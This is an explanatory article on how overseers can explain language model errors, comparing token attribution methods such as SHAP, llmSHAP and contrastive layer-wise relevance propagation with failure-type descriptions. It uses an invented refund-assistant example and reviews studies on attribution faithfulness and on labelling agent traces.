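# Explaining language model errors: token attribution and failure-type descriptions

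## Two ways to explain a wrong answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the likelier ones. This process doesn't produce a readable reason for the answer, so when the answer is wrong, people have to construct an explanation afterwards. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of such systems understandable, offers two broad kinds of explanation. One kind scores the parts of the input by how much each influenced the output. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for this, became popular for explaining simpler models that sort cases into classes. The other kind states what is wrong with the output, for instance that it breaks a rule or misreports a fact, and points to the evidence. Both matter to overseers, the people or teams responsible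 for noticing, judging and correcting what a deployed model does.

### A refund that the policy rules out

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The prompt, which is the text given to the model, contains the shop's instructions, its policies and the customer's message. The refund policy reads, "Customers may claim a refund within 30 days of delivery." A customer writes, "My kettle arrived 45 days ago. Can I get a refund?" The assistant replies, "Yes, you can still get a refund after 45 days."

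To explain this reply by scores, the overseer first picks a number that represents the error. A natural choice is the log probability that the model's first word is "Yes" minus the log probability that it is "No". Suppose this difference is 1.8, which makes "Yes" about six times as probable as "No". The overseer deletes one passage of the prompt, runs the model again and records the new difference. The passage's score is the original difference minus the new one. The overseer then puts the passage back and repeats the process for the next.

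| Passage of the prompt | Preference for "Yes" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Be friendly and look for a solution." | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| "Customers may claim a refund within 30 days of delivery." | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| "Customers may exchange an item within 60 days of delivery." | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| "My kettle arrived 45 days ago." | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The clause on exchanges contributed most to the "Yes". Without it, the preference turns negative, so "No" becomes the more likely answer. The refund clause pushed weakly toward "No", the correct answer. An overseer might suspect that the model applied the exchange deadline to a refund, but the scores alone don't prove this.

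The other explanation is that the reply contradicts the refund policy. The assistant wrote, "Yes, you can still get a refund after 45 days," but the policy reads, "Customers may claim a refund within 30 days of delivery."

The table is an example of token attribution, which gives each token or passage of the input a score for how much it raised or lowered a chosen number computed from the model's output. It is also contrastive attribution, because the chosen number here compares a wrong token with a named correct one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this form to errors on standard tests. The three lines are a failure-type description, which consists of a failure type (a named way in which an output or action falls short of a stated standard), the standard itself, and the passage or step that shows the shortfall.

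### What each explanation is an answer to

An attribution depends on which number is chosen. If the overseer had asked about the token "45" in the reply, the customer's message would probably have scored highest, since the model most likely copied the figure from there. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for such items (numbers, years, names), because people who check an answer often care about one detail of it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores input tokens for their effect on a single output token, on the whole probability distribution or on the model's uncertainty. The same reply therefore has many attributions, each showing which parts of the input affected a particular number.

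Those questions also apply to correct replies. If the assistant had correctly answered "No", the same deletions would have produced a table of the same form, with nothing in it to show that the answer was right. In the kettle case, the overseer judged that "No" was the better word because they had read the policy.

A failure-type description states where the output falls short, and it can change while the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose the shop had extended its refund period to 60 days last week and nobody had updated the prompt. The reply would then be correct, by luck, and would no longer contradict the policy, but every score in the table would stay the same. Two errors can also have the same failure-type description and very different scores. For example, a second shop's prompt might contain no exchange clause, and its assistant might still promise the refund because the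 instruction to be friendly outweighs the deadline.

Tan and colleagues look inside models because of this ambiguity. They argue that studies of outputs characterise "what fails rather than why failures occur", since similar errors can come from too little weight on relevant words, too much on irrelevant ones, or a bias in the model's internal representations. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "what matters" from "what went wrong".

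The distinction is less clean than those phrases suggest. Attribution explains "why" only in a narrow sense. It can identify the exchange clause as an influence on the answer, but the reason the model gave that clause so much weight lies in its training. Some failure types are also defined partly by their cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes "Insufficient Context" in its list of agent failures. This label applies when missing information in the input causes an error of reasoning or decision, so nobody can assign it from the incorrect sentence alone.

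The two kinds of explanation can also go wrong in different ways. The main worry with attribution is faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Researchers usually test it by changing inputs or internal states. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deletion test, in which researchers remove tokens in order of their scores and watch the output's probability. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the top-ranked tokens, and a small drop in probability means that those tokens contained most of what the model relied on. Liu and colleagues ran token-removal tests on six models and two datasets, and two of their methods beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

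Scores like those in the table measure the effect of deleting one part of the input at a time, so they can mislead when parts overlap. If the shop had stated the exchange deadline twice, deleting either copy alone might change almost nothing, and both copies would score near zero even though together they decided the answer. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by averaging how much each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. SHAP methods estimate this value for a model's inputs.

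Some models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that this reasoning may persuade a reader without reflecting what caused the answer, so it may be an unreliable third source of explanations, though a convenient one.

A failure-type description is simpler to check than a token attribution. The reader checks whether the policy contains the quoted clause, whether the reply conflicts with it, and whether the named type fits the conflict. Anyone who can read the clause and the reply can dispute the label. This check cannot settle whether the standard was the right one to apply.

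### From one reply to a whole run

Many assistants are now agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a program that looks up an order or one that pays out money. An agent's execution trace is a log of the messages, tool calls, tool results and intermediate reasoning in a run. If the shop's assistant were an agent, its trace might show that it fetched the delivery date, misread the month, concluded that the kettle was 15 days old and issued the refund. The refund would be the visible error, but the label should describe the earlier misreading that caused it. *Diagnosing with Insights* describes this pattern, in which a single failed step leads to the later problems that people observe.

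Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give examples of careful trace labels in *TRAIL*. They collected traces in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for software logs that stores each operation as a separate record, and had people with debugging experience annotate them. Each annotation gives the error's category, the location of the faulty record, a quotation as evidence, a short description and an impact of low, medium or high. In one example, an agent printed a tool's entire output although its instructions capped printouts at 500 characters. The annotation lists this error under "Context Handling Failures" and rates its impact as medium.

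*UniACE* (2026) uses a simple program to recognise timeouts and overlong histories, mainly from signals that the software emits at run time. For errors of reasoning it uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels the output or trace of another model. *CocoaBench* (2026) gives its judge the task, the expected answer, a summary of the run, a shortened trace and a list of failure codes. The shortened trace omits screenshots and cuts most observations to a few hundred characters, so the judge cannot label what was removed. *CocoaBench* also instructs the judge to include a code whenever the failure matches it even partially. This lowers the risk of missing a type but raises the count of every type on the list, which matters when comparing the counts.

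A judge's labels also need checking. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), off-the-shelf models labeled whole debates between models. They sometimes got broad categories right but did poorly on fine-grained ones, especially when the label depended on linking a failure to a particular turn or deciding whether a later turn had repaired it.

### What the overseer must be able to reach

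Writers on audits usually grade access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they do not all define these terms the same way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access means a limited view of a model's workings, such as its probabilities or the activity of its internal units. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use the term for a company that holds the prompts, logs and tool records of its own deployment but nothing from inside the model. A shop that rents its model from a provider has grey-box access by the second definition but may have only black-box access by the first, so it is more useful to ask what information the shop can get.

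At a minimum, the overseer will be able to send prompts and read replies. This is enough for attribution by deletion if the overseer can turn each reply into a number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) did this by measuring how similar each new reply was to the reply to the full prompt. That looks risky for the kettle example, because "you can still get a refund" and "you can no longer get a refund" share most of their words, so the similarity might stay high when the answer flips. Counting how many of 20 repeated replies begin with "Yes" would track the error better. Repetition is hard to avoid anyway, since models usually draw their words at random from the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies. With 20 replies to each of the five prompt versions needed for the table above, explaining one sentence takes 100 queries.

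*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) is more sceptical about token scoring and finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

Output probabilities mean fewer runs, because one run per deletion is then enough to compare "Yes" with "No". OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer guide the company has since archived, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of a few of the most likely alternatives. Overseers can't count on having this option. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for developers who use OpenAI's software ignores requests for these values and always leaves the field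 empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the option, though a forum post is weak evidence about a whole range of products.

Other attribution methods need access to the model's internals. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the chosen number changes as each input token's numerical representation changes. Tan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the number and divides it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. They used openly available models with fewer than eight billion parameters. The shop could run its prompt through such a model, but the scores would explain the open model's answer, which may have different causes from the rented model's answer.

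A failure-type description requires the output or trace, a standard to judge it by, and a labeller, but no access to the model. The standard can be the hardest of these to obtain. A refund rule fits in one sentence, but an open question may have no agreed answer to compare the reply with.

Both kinds of explanation depend on records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the full text a model received is usually lost after the request unless someone logged it. Attribution also requires running the model again, and the provider may have changed it without notice. Someone can still assign a label after the model is gone if the shop kept the reply and the policy in force that day.

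### Five tasks of oversight

The first step is to find the errors. The customer with the kettle has no reason to complain about a "Yes", so the mistake may go unnoticed among thousands of similar-looking correct replies in the logs until the warehouse refuses the parcel. Agents' errors are even harder to find. Deshpande and colleagues argue that agent traces are too long and too numerous for people to review manually.

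Errors then need sorting by type and severity. If the shop has collected 200 faulty replies, it matters whether 150 of them misstate a deadline or only use the wrong form of address. The most common type may not be the most severe, since a rare type could cost the most money.

Tracing causes means asking what produced the error. The cause may be a passage in the prompt, an earlier step in the trace, an outdated document, an update by the provider or something in the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show from its own logs that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but only the provider can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples. Their list of possible causes also allows for a model that works as built, with no attacker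 involved, and still does harm, which is presumably where the kettle reply belongs.

The shop then chooses a fix. It could reword the exchange clause, separate the two deadlines under clear headings, switch models, or add a program that compares any promised refund with the delivery date before the reply goes out. Tan and colleagues suggest using attribution to find the parts of a prompt worth rewriting. To add the program, the shop needs to state the rule exactly, but it doesn't need to know why the model broke it. Whichever fix it chooses, the shop has to test the change on other questions, because a new wording that corrects the refund error might introduce errors in answers about exchanges.

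Last, someone has to explain the error to the customer, a manager, a regulator or a court. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want this explanation to withstand challenge, make sense to a non-specialist, state its uncertainty and meet legal deadlines. In the incident they describe, the firm reports high confidence in the provider's finding about the training data, medium confidence in its own reconstruction from logs, and low confidence in what outsiders observed of a model that has since changed. The buyer of the kettle can expect only the 30-day rule and an admission that the assistant misstated it. A regulator may also want to know why the error happened and whether it will happen again.

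## SHAP applied to a language model whose answers vary

The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, assumes that a given group of contributors always produces the same total. A language model breaks this assumption when it grants a refund request on one run and refuses the same request on the next. In llmSHAP, Naudot and colleagues apply the Shapley value to decision-support systems built on language models and work out which of its mathematical guarantees still hold when the model's answers vary.

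### Dividing the credit for a refund

In a simpler version of the kettle case, the assistant sees the order details and has to grant or refuse the refund. Three other parts of the prompt may affect its decision: the customer's plea (C), an instruction to be accommodating (I) and the 30-day policy (P). The overseer runs the prompt with every combination of these parts and records v, the probability that the assistant grants the refund. The numbers in this example are invented.

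| Parts present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 |
| I | 0.20 |
| P | 0.05 |
| C and I | 0.60 |
| C and P | 0.25 |
| I and P | 0.15 |
| C, I and P | 0.50 |

The Shapley value of part i is

value(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S is any subset of the parts other than i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change in v when part i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Three parts can join in six orders. The plea comes first in two of them, after the instruction alone in one, after the policy alone in one, and last in two. Its value is therefore

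1/3 × (0.30 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.25 − 0.05) + 1/3 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.283

The same calculation gives 0.183 for the instruction and −0.067 for the policy. The three values sum to 0.40, the rise from 0.10 with none of the parts to 0.50 with all of them. Shapley fixed the value with no parts present at zero, but Naudot and colleagues measure from its actual value because a language model answers even an empty prompt.

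The overseer learns from the scores that the policy had little effect on the model's answer. A clause that should have ruled out the refund lowered the probability of a refund by less than seven percentage points on average, while the plea raised it by 28. The scores don't show that granting the refund breaks the policy, and the overseer knows this only from reading the policy. The scores also don't distinguish a model that overlooked the clause from one that miscounted the 45 days.

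The table of v is more useful than the three scores for choosing a fix. The shop can't delete what customers write, but it can delete the instruction to be accommodating. That leaves the plea and the policy, and v falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A wrongful refund one time in four is still a lot, so the shop would probably also want a clearer policy or a program that checks the delivery date before issuing a refund.

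### Choices that change the scores

The scores depend on what the overseer puts in place of a removed part. Deleting the policy leaves a shop with no refund rule, which the assistant may never meet in practice. The overseer could instead replace it with a 60-day policy, under which the refund would be correct. Suppose the assistant then grants the refund in 90% of runs when the plea and the instruction are present. Restoring the real policy would lower v by 0.40, compared with 0.10 in the table above, where the policy was deleted. Both figures are correct, but they compare the real policy with different alternatives.

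*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages the probability of the original response over every token in the vocabulary, rather than choosing a single replacement. It puts each replacement in the original token's position and weights it by the probability the model assigns to it there, given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the real prompt to this average. A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with the replacements.

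In one example, a small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a prompt that had the labels "Passage" and "Question" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top replacement for it turned the label into something close to "Sentence". With "Sentence" as the label, the reply began by stating plainly that the answer was 1997. The method takes a lot of computing time because it runs the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position it scores. It also needs output probabilities, which many providers withhold.

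The size of the parts also affects the scores. If the overseer treats the plea and the instruction as one part, the formula gives 0.475 for the pair and −0.075 for the policy. The policy's score was −0.067 before, though its text and effects are the same. Using single tokens as parts makes this worse, because "30" and "days" mean little apart and would split the policy's score between them. llmSHAP lets the user choose the parts. They don't have to be text, and researchers have also computed SHAP scores over the results of rule checks on an agent's run.

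The overseer also has to choose which number to explain. Explaining the log odds, log(v / (1 − v)), instead of v increases the size of the policy's attribution from 24% to 30% of the plea's.

The similarity score that Naudot and colleagues used is harder to apply when answers are random, because its reference, the reply to the full prompt, is itself one random draw. With v at 0.50, the reference would be a refusal in half of all attempts. In those attempts, the scores would measure support for refusing, and the plea would probably get a negative score.

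### The number of runs

A prompt with n parts has 2^n subsets, so three parts require eight model runs and twenty require 1,048,576. A program that runs the model again each time the formula uses a subset needs n times as many runs, or nearly 21 million for twenty parts. Storing and reusing each result avoids the repeated runs, but the number of runs still doubles with each added part.

Sampling makes SHAP practical for larger prompts. The overseer shuffles the parts into a random order, adds them one at a time and records the change in v at each step. A part's estimated score is the average change in v when that part is added, taken over many random orders. For twenty parts, 200 orders take about 3,800 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

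Naudot and colleagues also propose a sliding window. They compute Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts while everything outside the window stays in the prompt, then move the window along by one part and average the results. A window of three over twenty parts takes 144 runs. A window of one is the same as leaving out one part at a time, which takes 21. In the refund example, the shortcuts give these scores:

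| Part | Shapley value | Window of two | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea | 0.283 | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| Instruction | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Policy | −0.067 | −0.075 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.50 |

All three methods rank the parts in the same order here, but only the Shapley values add up to the actual rise of 0.40. The shortcuts are riskier in long prompts. For example, if the shop states a deadline twice, ten passages apart, a window of three never removes both copies at once.

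### Which guarantees survive random answers

Three guarantees make the Shapley value attractive. Under efficiency, the scores add up to the total change. Under symmetry, two parts that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores. Under the null-player rule, a part that never changes anything gets zero. Naudot and colleagues checked their variants against all three:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
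|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run each time | lost | kept | kept |
| Shapley value, stored results | kept | kept | kept |
| Sliding window | lost | lost | kept |
| Leaving one out | lost | kept | kept |

Efficiency fails when the overseer reruns the model each time a subset appears in the calculation. Each intermediate subset enters the sum with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another, and the two entries cancel only if they are equal. If the model grants the refund in 30% of replies the first time the overseer tests the plea alone and in 35% the next time, the entries differ by five percentage points and don't cancel.

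The guarantees marked as kept are weaker than they look. Symmetry and the null-player rule apply only if the measured values are exactly equal, and Naudot and colleagues say they don't claim this is likely. With random replies, a sentence with no influence will usually show some small difference by chance, which makes its score differ from zero.

Storing results restores all three guarantees, but it can hide the randomness. Suppose the overseer runs each subset of the refund prompt once and stores a 1 for a refund and a 0 for a refusal. The total to be divided would be 1 in 45% of attempts, 0 in 50% and −1 in 5%. The scores would add up to that total every time, but a second attempt could give a completely different explanation. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make a model look less variable than it is in use.

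Averaging over many replies to each subset is the better remedy, though it doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new replies for every comparison. It also needs many replies. With 20 for each of the eight subsets, the policy's score of −0.067 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.067, so the overseer could not tell from those 160 replies whether the policy had any effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 220 replies per subset, or nearly 1,800 to explain one decision.

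Naudot and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and speed on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, and each symptom counted as one part. They compared the other methods with Shapley values computed from new model runs. Shapley values computed from stored results stayed closest to this standard as the number of symptoms changed, leaving one out fluctuated most, and a window of three fell between them. Between four and ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both Shapley methods and roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms for leaving one out and the window.

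They conclude that a smaller window does not make the approximation proportionately worse, so a fast method may be good enough. The test used a low-randomness setting and only two timed runs for each number of symptoms. It also measured how close the approximation was to the Shapley value, but not whether the Shapley value describes what drove the diagnosis.

### Tests of faithfulness

Shapley values for passages of a prompt have one advantage over gradient-based scores, which is that every difference in the formula comes from running the model on a changed prompt. However, those changed prompts may not resemble the prompts the model receives in use, and an average over them may not describe the one prompt that produced the error.

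Several faithfulness tests from 2026 covered a wider range of attribution methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, first identified a flaw in an existing test. The test blanks out words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score, and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. A method that gives many words high scores therefore keeps more of the text and looks more faithful. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on the measure of whether the kept words suffice, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21 words and reached only 0.032 to 0.089.

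Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text, and varied that share from 5% to 95%. They compared eight methods with random scores on a Llama model and a Mistral model, using five datasets. When the test kept the high-scoring words, all eight methods beat random scores on average. When it removed those words, three of the eight did worse than random on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method did best on the removal test.

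The methods showed an advantage over random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, but they don't settle on either reason. An overseer is likely to read only a handful of top-scoring words, and the methods showed no advantage when so few words were kept. SHAP was not one of the methods tested, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

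*Probabilistic Attribution* compares the vocabulary-averaging method with five others, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley-style scores from gradients. On six models with fewer than two billion parameters, the vocabulary-averaging method usually did better than the others or came close to them. The comparison used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank the methods.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with measured effects inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the internal activity of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) as a long list of features, few of them active at any moment. They trained a small classifier to use these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and scored each feature's influence on the classifier with SHAP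 and two gradient-based methods. They then strengthened 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the lowest was not statistically significant. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were all slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero. An overseer therefore learns little about whether a ranking is right by running a second attribution method and getting a similar one.

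Scores for individual sentences did better on direction than scores averaged over many sentences, even when Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features. This is a reason to explain the particular reply that went wrong rather than rely on an average for the whole system.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the affected features with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.520. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. A simpler version of this problem occurs if the shop forgot to include its refund policy in the prompt, because there is then no policy passage to score.

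These results apply only partly to llmSHAP. They come from one task and one layer of GPT-2, a small, old model. The scores explained the classifier, but the effects were measured on GPT-2's own choice of words, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference between the two. llmSHAP avoids this problem because it changes passages of the prompt and measures the reply of the same system it explains. The warning about agreement between methods still seems to apply to any attribution that nobody has checked against a direct change to the system.

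### SHAP on programming tasks

Evidence from software engineering is more encouraging. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which scores whole requirements in a programming prompt or whole statements in a piece of code. It uses ordinary queries, so it also works on closed models. A language model splits written prompts into requirements. Over ten repetitions, the most common split of a prompt appeared 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for the least stable prompt. As the refund example showed, a different split can change the scores.

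Vitale and colleagues tested fidelity by inserting a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into prompts for writing or summarising code. They kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same, so the sentence should score close to zero. The scores for each prompt sum to 1. Across four models and both tasks, FeatureSHAP's average score for the sentence ranged from 0.010 to 0.049, and its median was zero in every setting. The average ranged from 0.041 to 0.102 for TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, and from 0.161 to 0.194 for random scoring.

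A harder version used a sentence from another programming task, and FeatureSHAP's averages were 0.009 to 0.035. For comparison, Vitale and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores by reading only the prompt and the output, and its averages were 0.014 to 0.031. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of the eight comparisons, but the margins were small for a method that tests the model being explained.

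The screening also favoured FeatureSHAP, because removing the whole inserted sentence restores the original prompt, whose output is already known to be identical. TokenSHAP removes the sentence one token at a time, which leaves unscreened fragments. In code generation, between 127 and 395 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks passed the screening for nonsensical sentences. About 13% were excluded because they had too many parts, but in most of the other excluded tasks the inserted sentence must have changed the code in some detail. The test doesn't cover those cases or check whether the important requirements get the right scores.

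FeatureSHAP's clearest advantage over TokenSHAP is that it is faster and cheaper. For code generation, it needed about seven altered prompts per explanation, against 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015. Seven altered prompts are probably too few to approximate a full Shapley average for most tasks, so FeatureSHAP's scores may be closer to those from leaving out one requirement at a time.

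Vitale and colleagues then surveyed 37 people whom they call practitioners. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry, all recruited through the research team's academic network. Each person saw six outputs with the influential parts of the input highlighted. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example got a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output, but they could say only whether the highlighting looked right to them, because they couldn't see what had influenced the model. The survey also had no comparison group without highlights, so it can't show that the explanations led to better decisions.

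In the comments, one participant said they would rewrite the prompt if they saw that the model had put little weight on part of the request. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and neglected the others. Vitale and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean either that the model ignored the requirement or that it would have met it without being told. They did not test whether the generated code worked, because attribution does not depend on the code being correct. A developer who finds a low score still has to check the code against the requirement.

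## Tracing benchmark errors to the words of the prompt

The kettle table was a small example of contrastive attribution, which compares a wrong token with a correct one. Tan and colleagues at the Southern University of Science and Technology and Microsoft applied it to 926 failures on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. GAIA2 tests agents in a simulated world of apps such as messaging and a calendar. MATH consists of mathematics problems, and EvalPlus of programming tasks. The failures came from small open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

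### From a failed answer to a pair of tokens

In one IFEval task, the user asks for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." The smallest Qwen3 model began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma.

Tan and colleagues first look for the target token, the earliest token at which the output goes wrong. In the itinerary, this is the comma after "halls". They then look for a contrast token, an alternative that would lead to a correct answer. In the itinerary, this is "and". To find it, they check the ten tokens the model ranked highest at that position and take the highest-ranked one that works. If none works, they check the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if those fail too, a person proposes a token.

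The next step is to subtract the contrast token's logit from the target token's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the tokens' log probabilities, so it is the same kind of number as the preference for "Yes" over "No" in the kettle example. Tan and colleagues keep a case only if the difference is greater than 1, which means the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the right one. Rounding inside the computer can shift the difference by about 0.5, so a smaller difference might come only from rounding.

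The subtraction also removes influences that the two tokens share. The words "golden halls" raise the logits of both the comma and "and" because the sentence is likely to continue after them. An attribution of the comma alone would credit these words for that increase, which has nothing to do with the error.

### Passing the difference back through the network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 28 of them in the smallest Qwen3 model. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit difference back through these layers in proportion to what each hidden state contributed. Suppose a unit in the network adds contributions of 5, 1 and −2 to reach a value of 4, and has a relevance of 2 to pass back. Its three inputs then receive 2.5, 0.5 and −1. Repeating this through all the layers gives each input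 token a score. In the itinerary, tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the comma, and those with negative scores pushed it towards "and". Tan and colleagues display the scores as a heatmap, with each token of the prompt coloured red or blue.

The attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, multiplies quantities as well as adding them, so it needs its own rule for assigning relevance. Tan and colleagues use the variant from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024), which splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. It scores all the tokens and hidden states with about as much computation as one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Deleting tokens one at a time would take one run per token, and the average GAIA2 input has 12,374 tokens.

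With the equal split, the scores can wrongly depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2, 3 and 4. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 of the final 24 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. A deletion test would score all three equally, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole 24. The paper also reports tests of BERT, an older language model, on two sets of film reviews. In those tests, scores from CP-LRP, a simpler variant that doesn't pass relevance through the attention weights, matched the effects of deletion better than AttnLRP's did.

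Unlike Shapley values, AttnLRP's scores also don't have to add up to the number they explain, so a heatmap may not account for all of the preference.

When the heatmap is unclear, Tan and colleagues build an attribution graph. Each node is the hidden state of one token at one layer, and each connection shows how much relevance passed between two nodes. Calculating these connections directly requires a backward pass for every token at every layer, so they process several tokens in one pass. On one data-centre GPU, processing eight tokens at a time cut the calculation for 1,508 tokens from 6.2 seconds to 2.7. They then remove the weakest connections so that a person can read the graph.

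### Too little weight, too much weight and an unexplained digit

In the itinerary, the word "commas" should have counted against writing a comma, but it had no negative score for the smallest model. It had a clearly negative score for the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting relevant tokens. In an appendix, they say AttnLRP finds "not allowed" and "commas" important in the same task. Both descriptions could be true if mentioning commas made the small model more likely to write one.

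A coding task shows the opposite pattern, in which the model gives irrelevant tokens too much weight. The model had to write a function that takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the even digits between them in ascending order. One example in the prompt gives the larger number first, so the program has to start counting from the smaller of the two. After "for num in range", the smallest model wrote "(a" instead of the correct "(min". Its heatmap shows a strong influence from the "(a" in the function's first line, which suggests that the model copied the name from there. The same token had much less influence in the 8-billion-parameter model.

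Heatmaps don't always help. In another IFEval task, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap shows strong scores for both options, although the final logit difference of 5.25 made "First" about 190 times as probable. According to the attribution graph, support for the brackets exceeded support for "First" at layer 16, but large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 reversed this. The graph shows where the model came to favor the wrong token but gives an overseer little to act on. The prompt is more helpful. In it, "First" comes right after the request, so the model probably just kept copying.

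In a mathematics problem, the smallest model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4. The next digit should have been 1, since the result is about 1.415, but the model ranked 0 higher. Neither the heatmap nor the graph showed why. The model's input contained all the numbers, and the error presumably occurred while it was computing the power. Tan and colleagues think that explaining the error may require tracing individual units inside the hidden states, which they left for later work.

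In the graph for another mathematics error, most of the influence came from the marker at the beginning of the text, and very little came from the written reasoning. Models often attend heavily to this marker whatever the text contains, so the result suggests a built-in bias. Rewording the problem might not help, because its words weren't the main influence.

### How many failures the method could explain

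Most of the failures never reached the attribution stage, because Tan and colleagues couldn't find a usable pair of tokens.

| Benchmark | Failures | No contrast token found | Usable token pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 265 | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (agents) | 300 | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 36.8% | 19.6% |

These percentages amount to about 196 of the 926 failures, or roughly one in five. Failures were most often excluded because the contrast token didn't lead the model back to a correct answer. A weak model may make another mistake a few words later, even after the first is corrected. In addition, 43.3% of the coding failures had no identifiable target token, perhaps because a program can fail without any single token being wrong. Other cases were excluded because the output never ended or the logit difference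 was too small. The figures for the separate stages don't quite add up to the final shares, so they are best read as approximate.

The usable cases therefore over-represent errors that consist of one slip in an otherwise recoverable answer. Tan and colleagues suggest they could relax the requirement. They tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 randomly chosen cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

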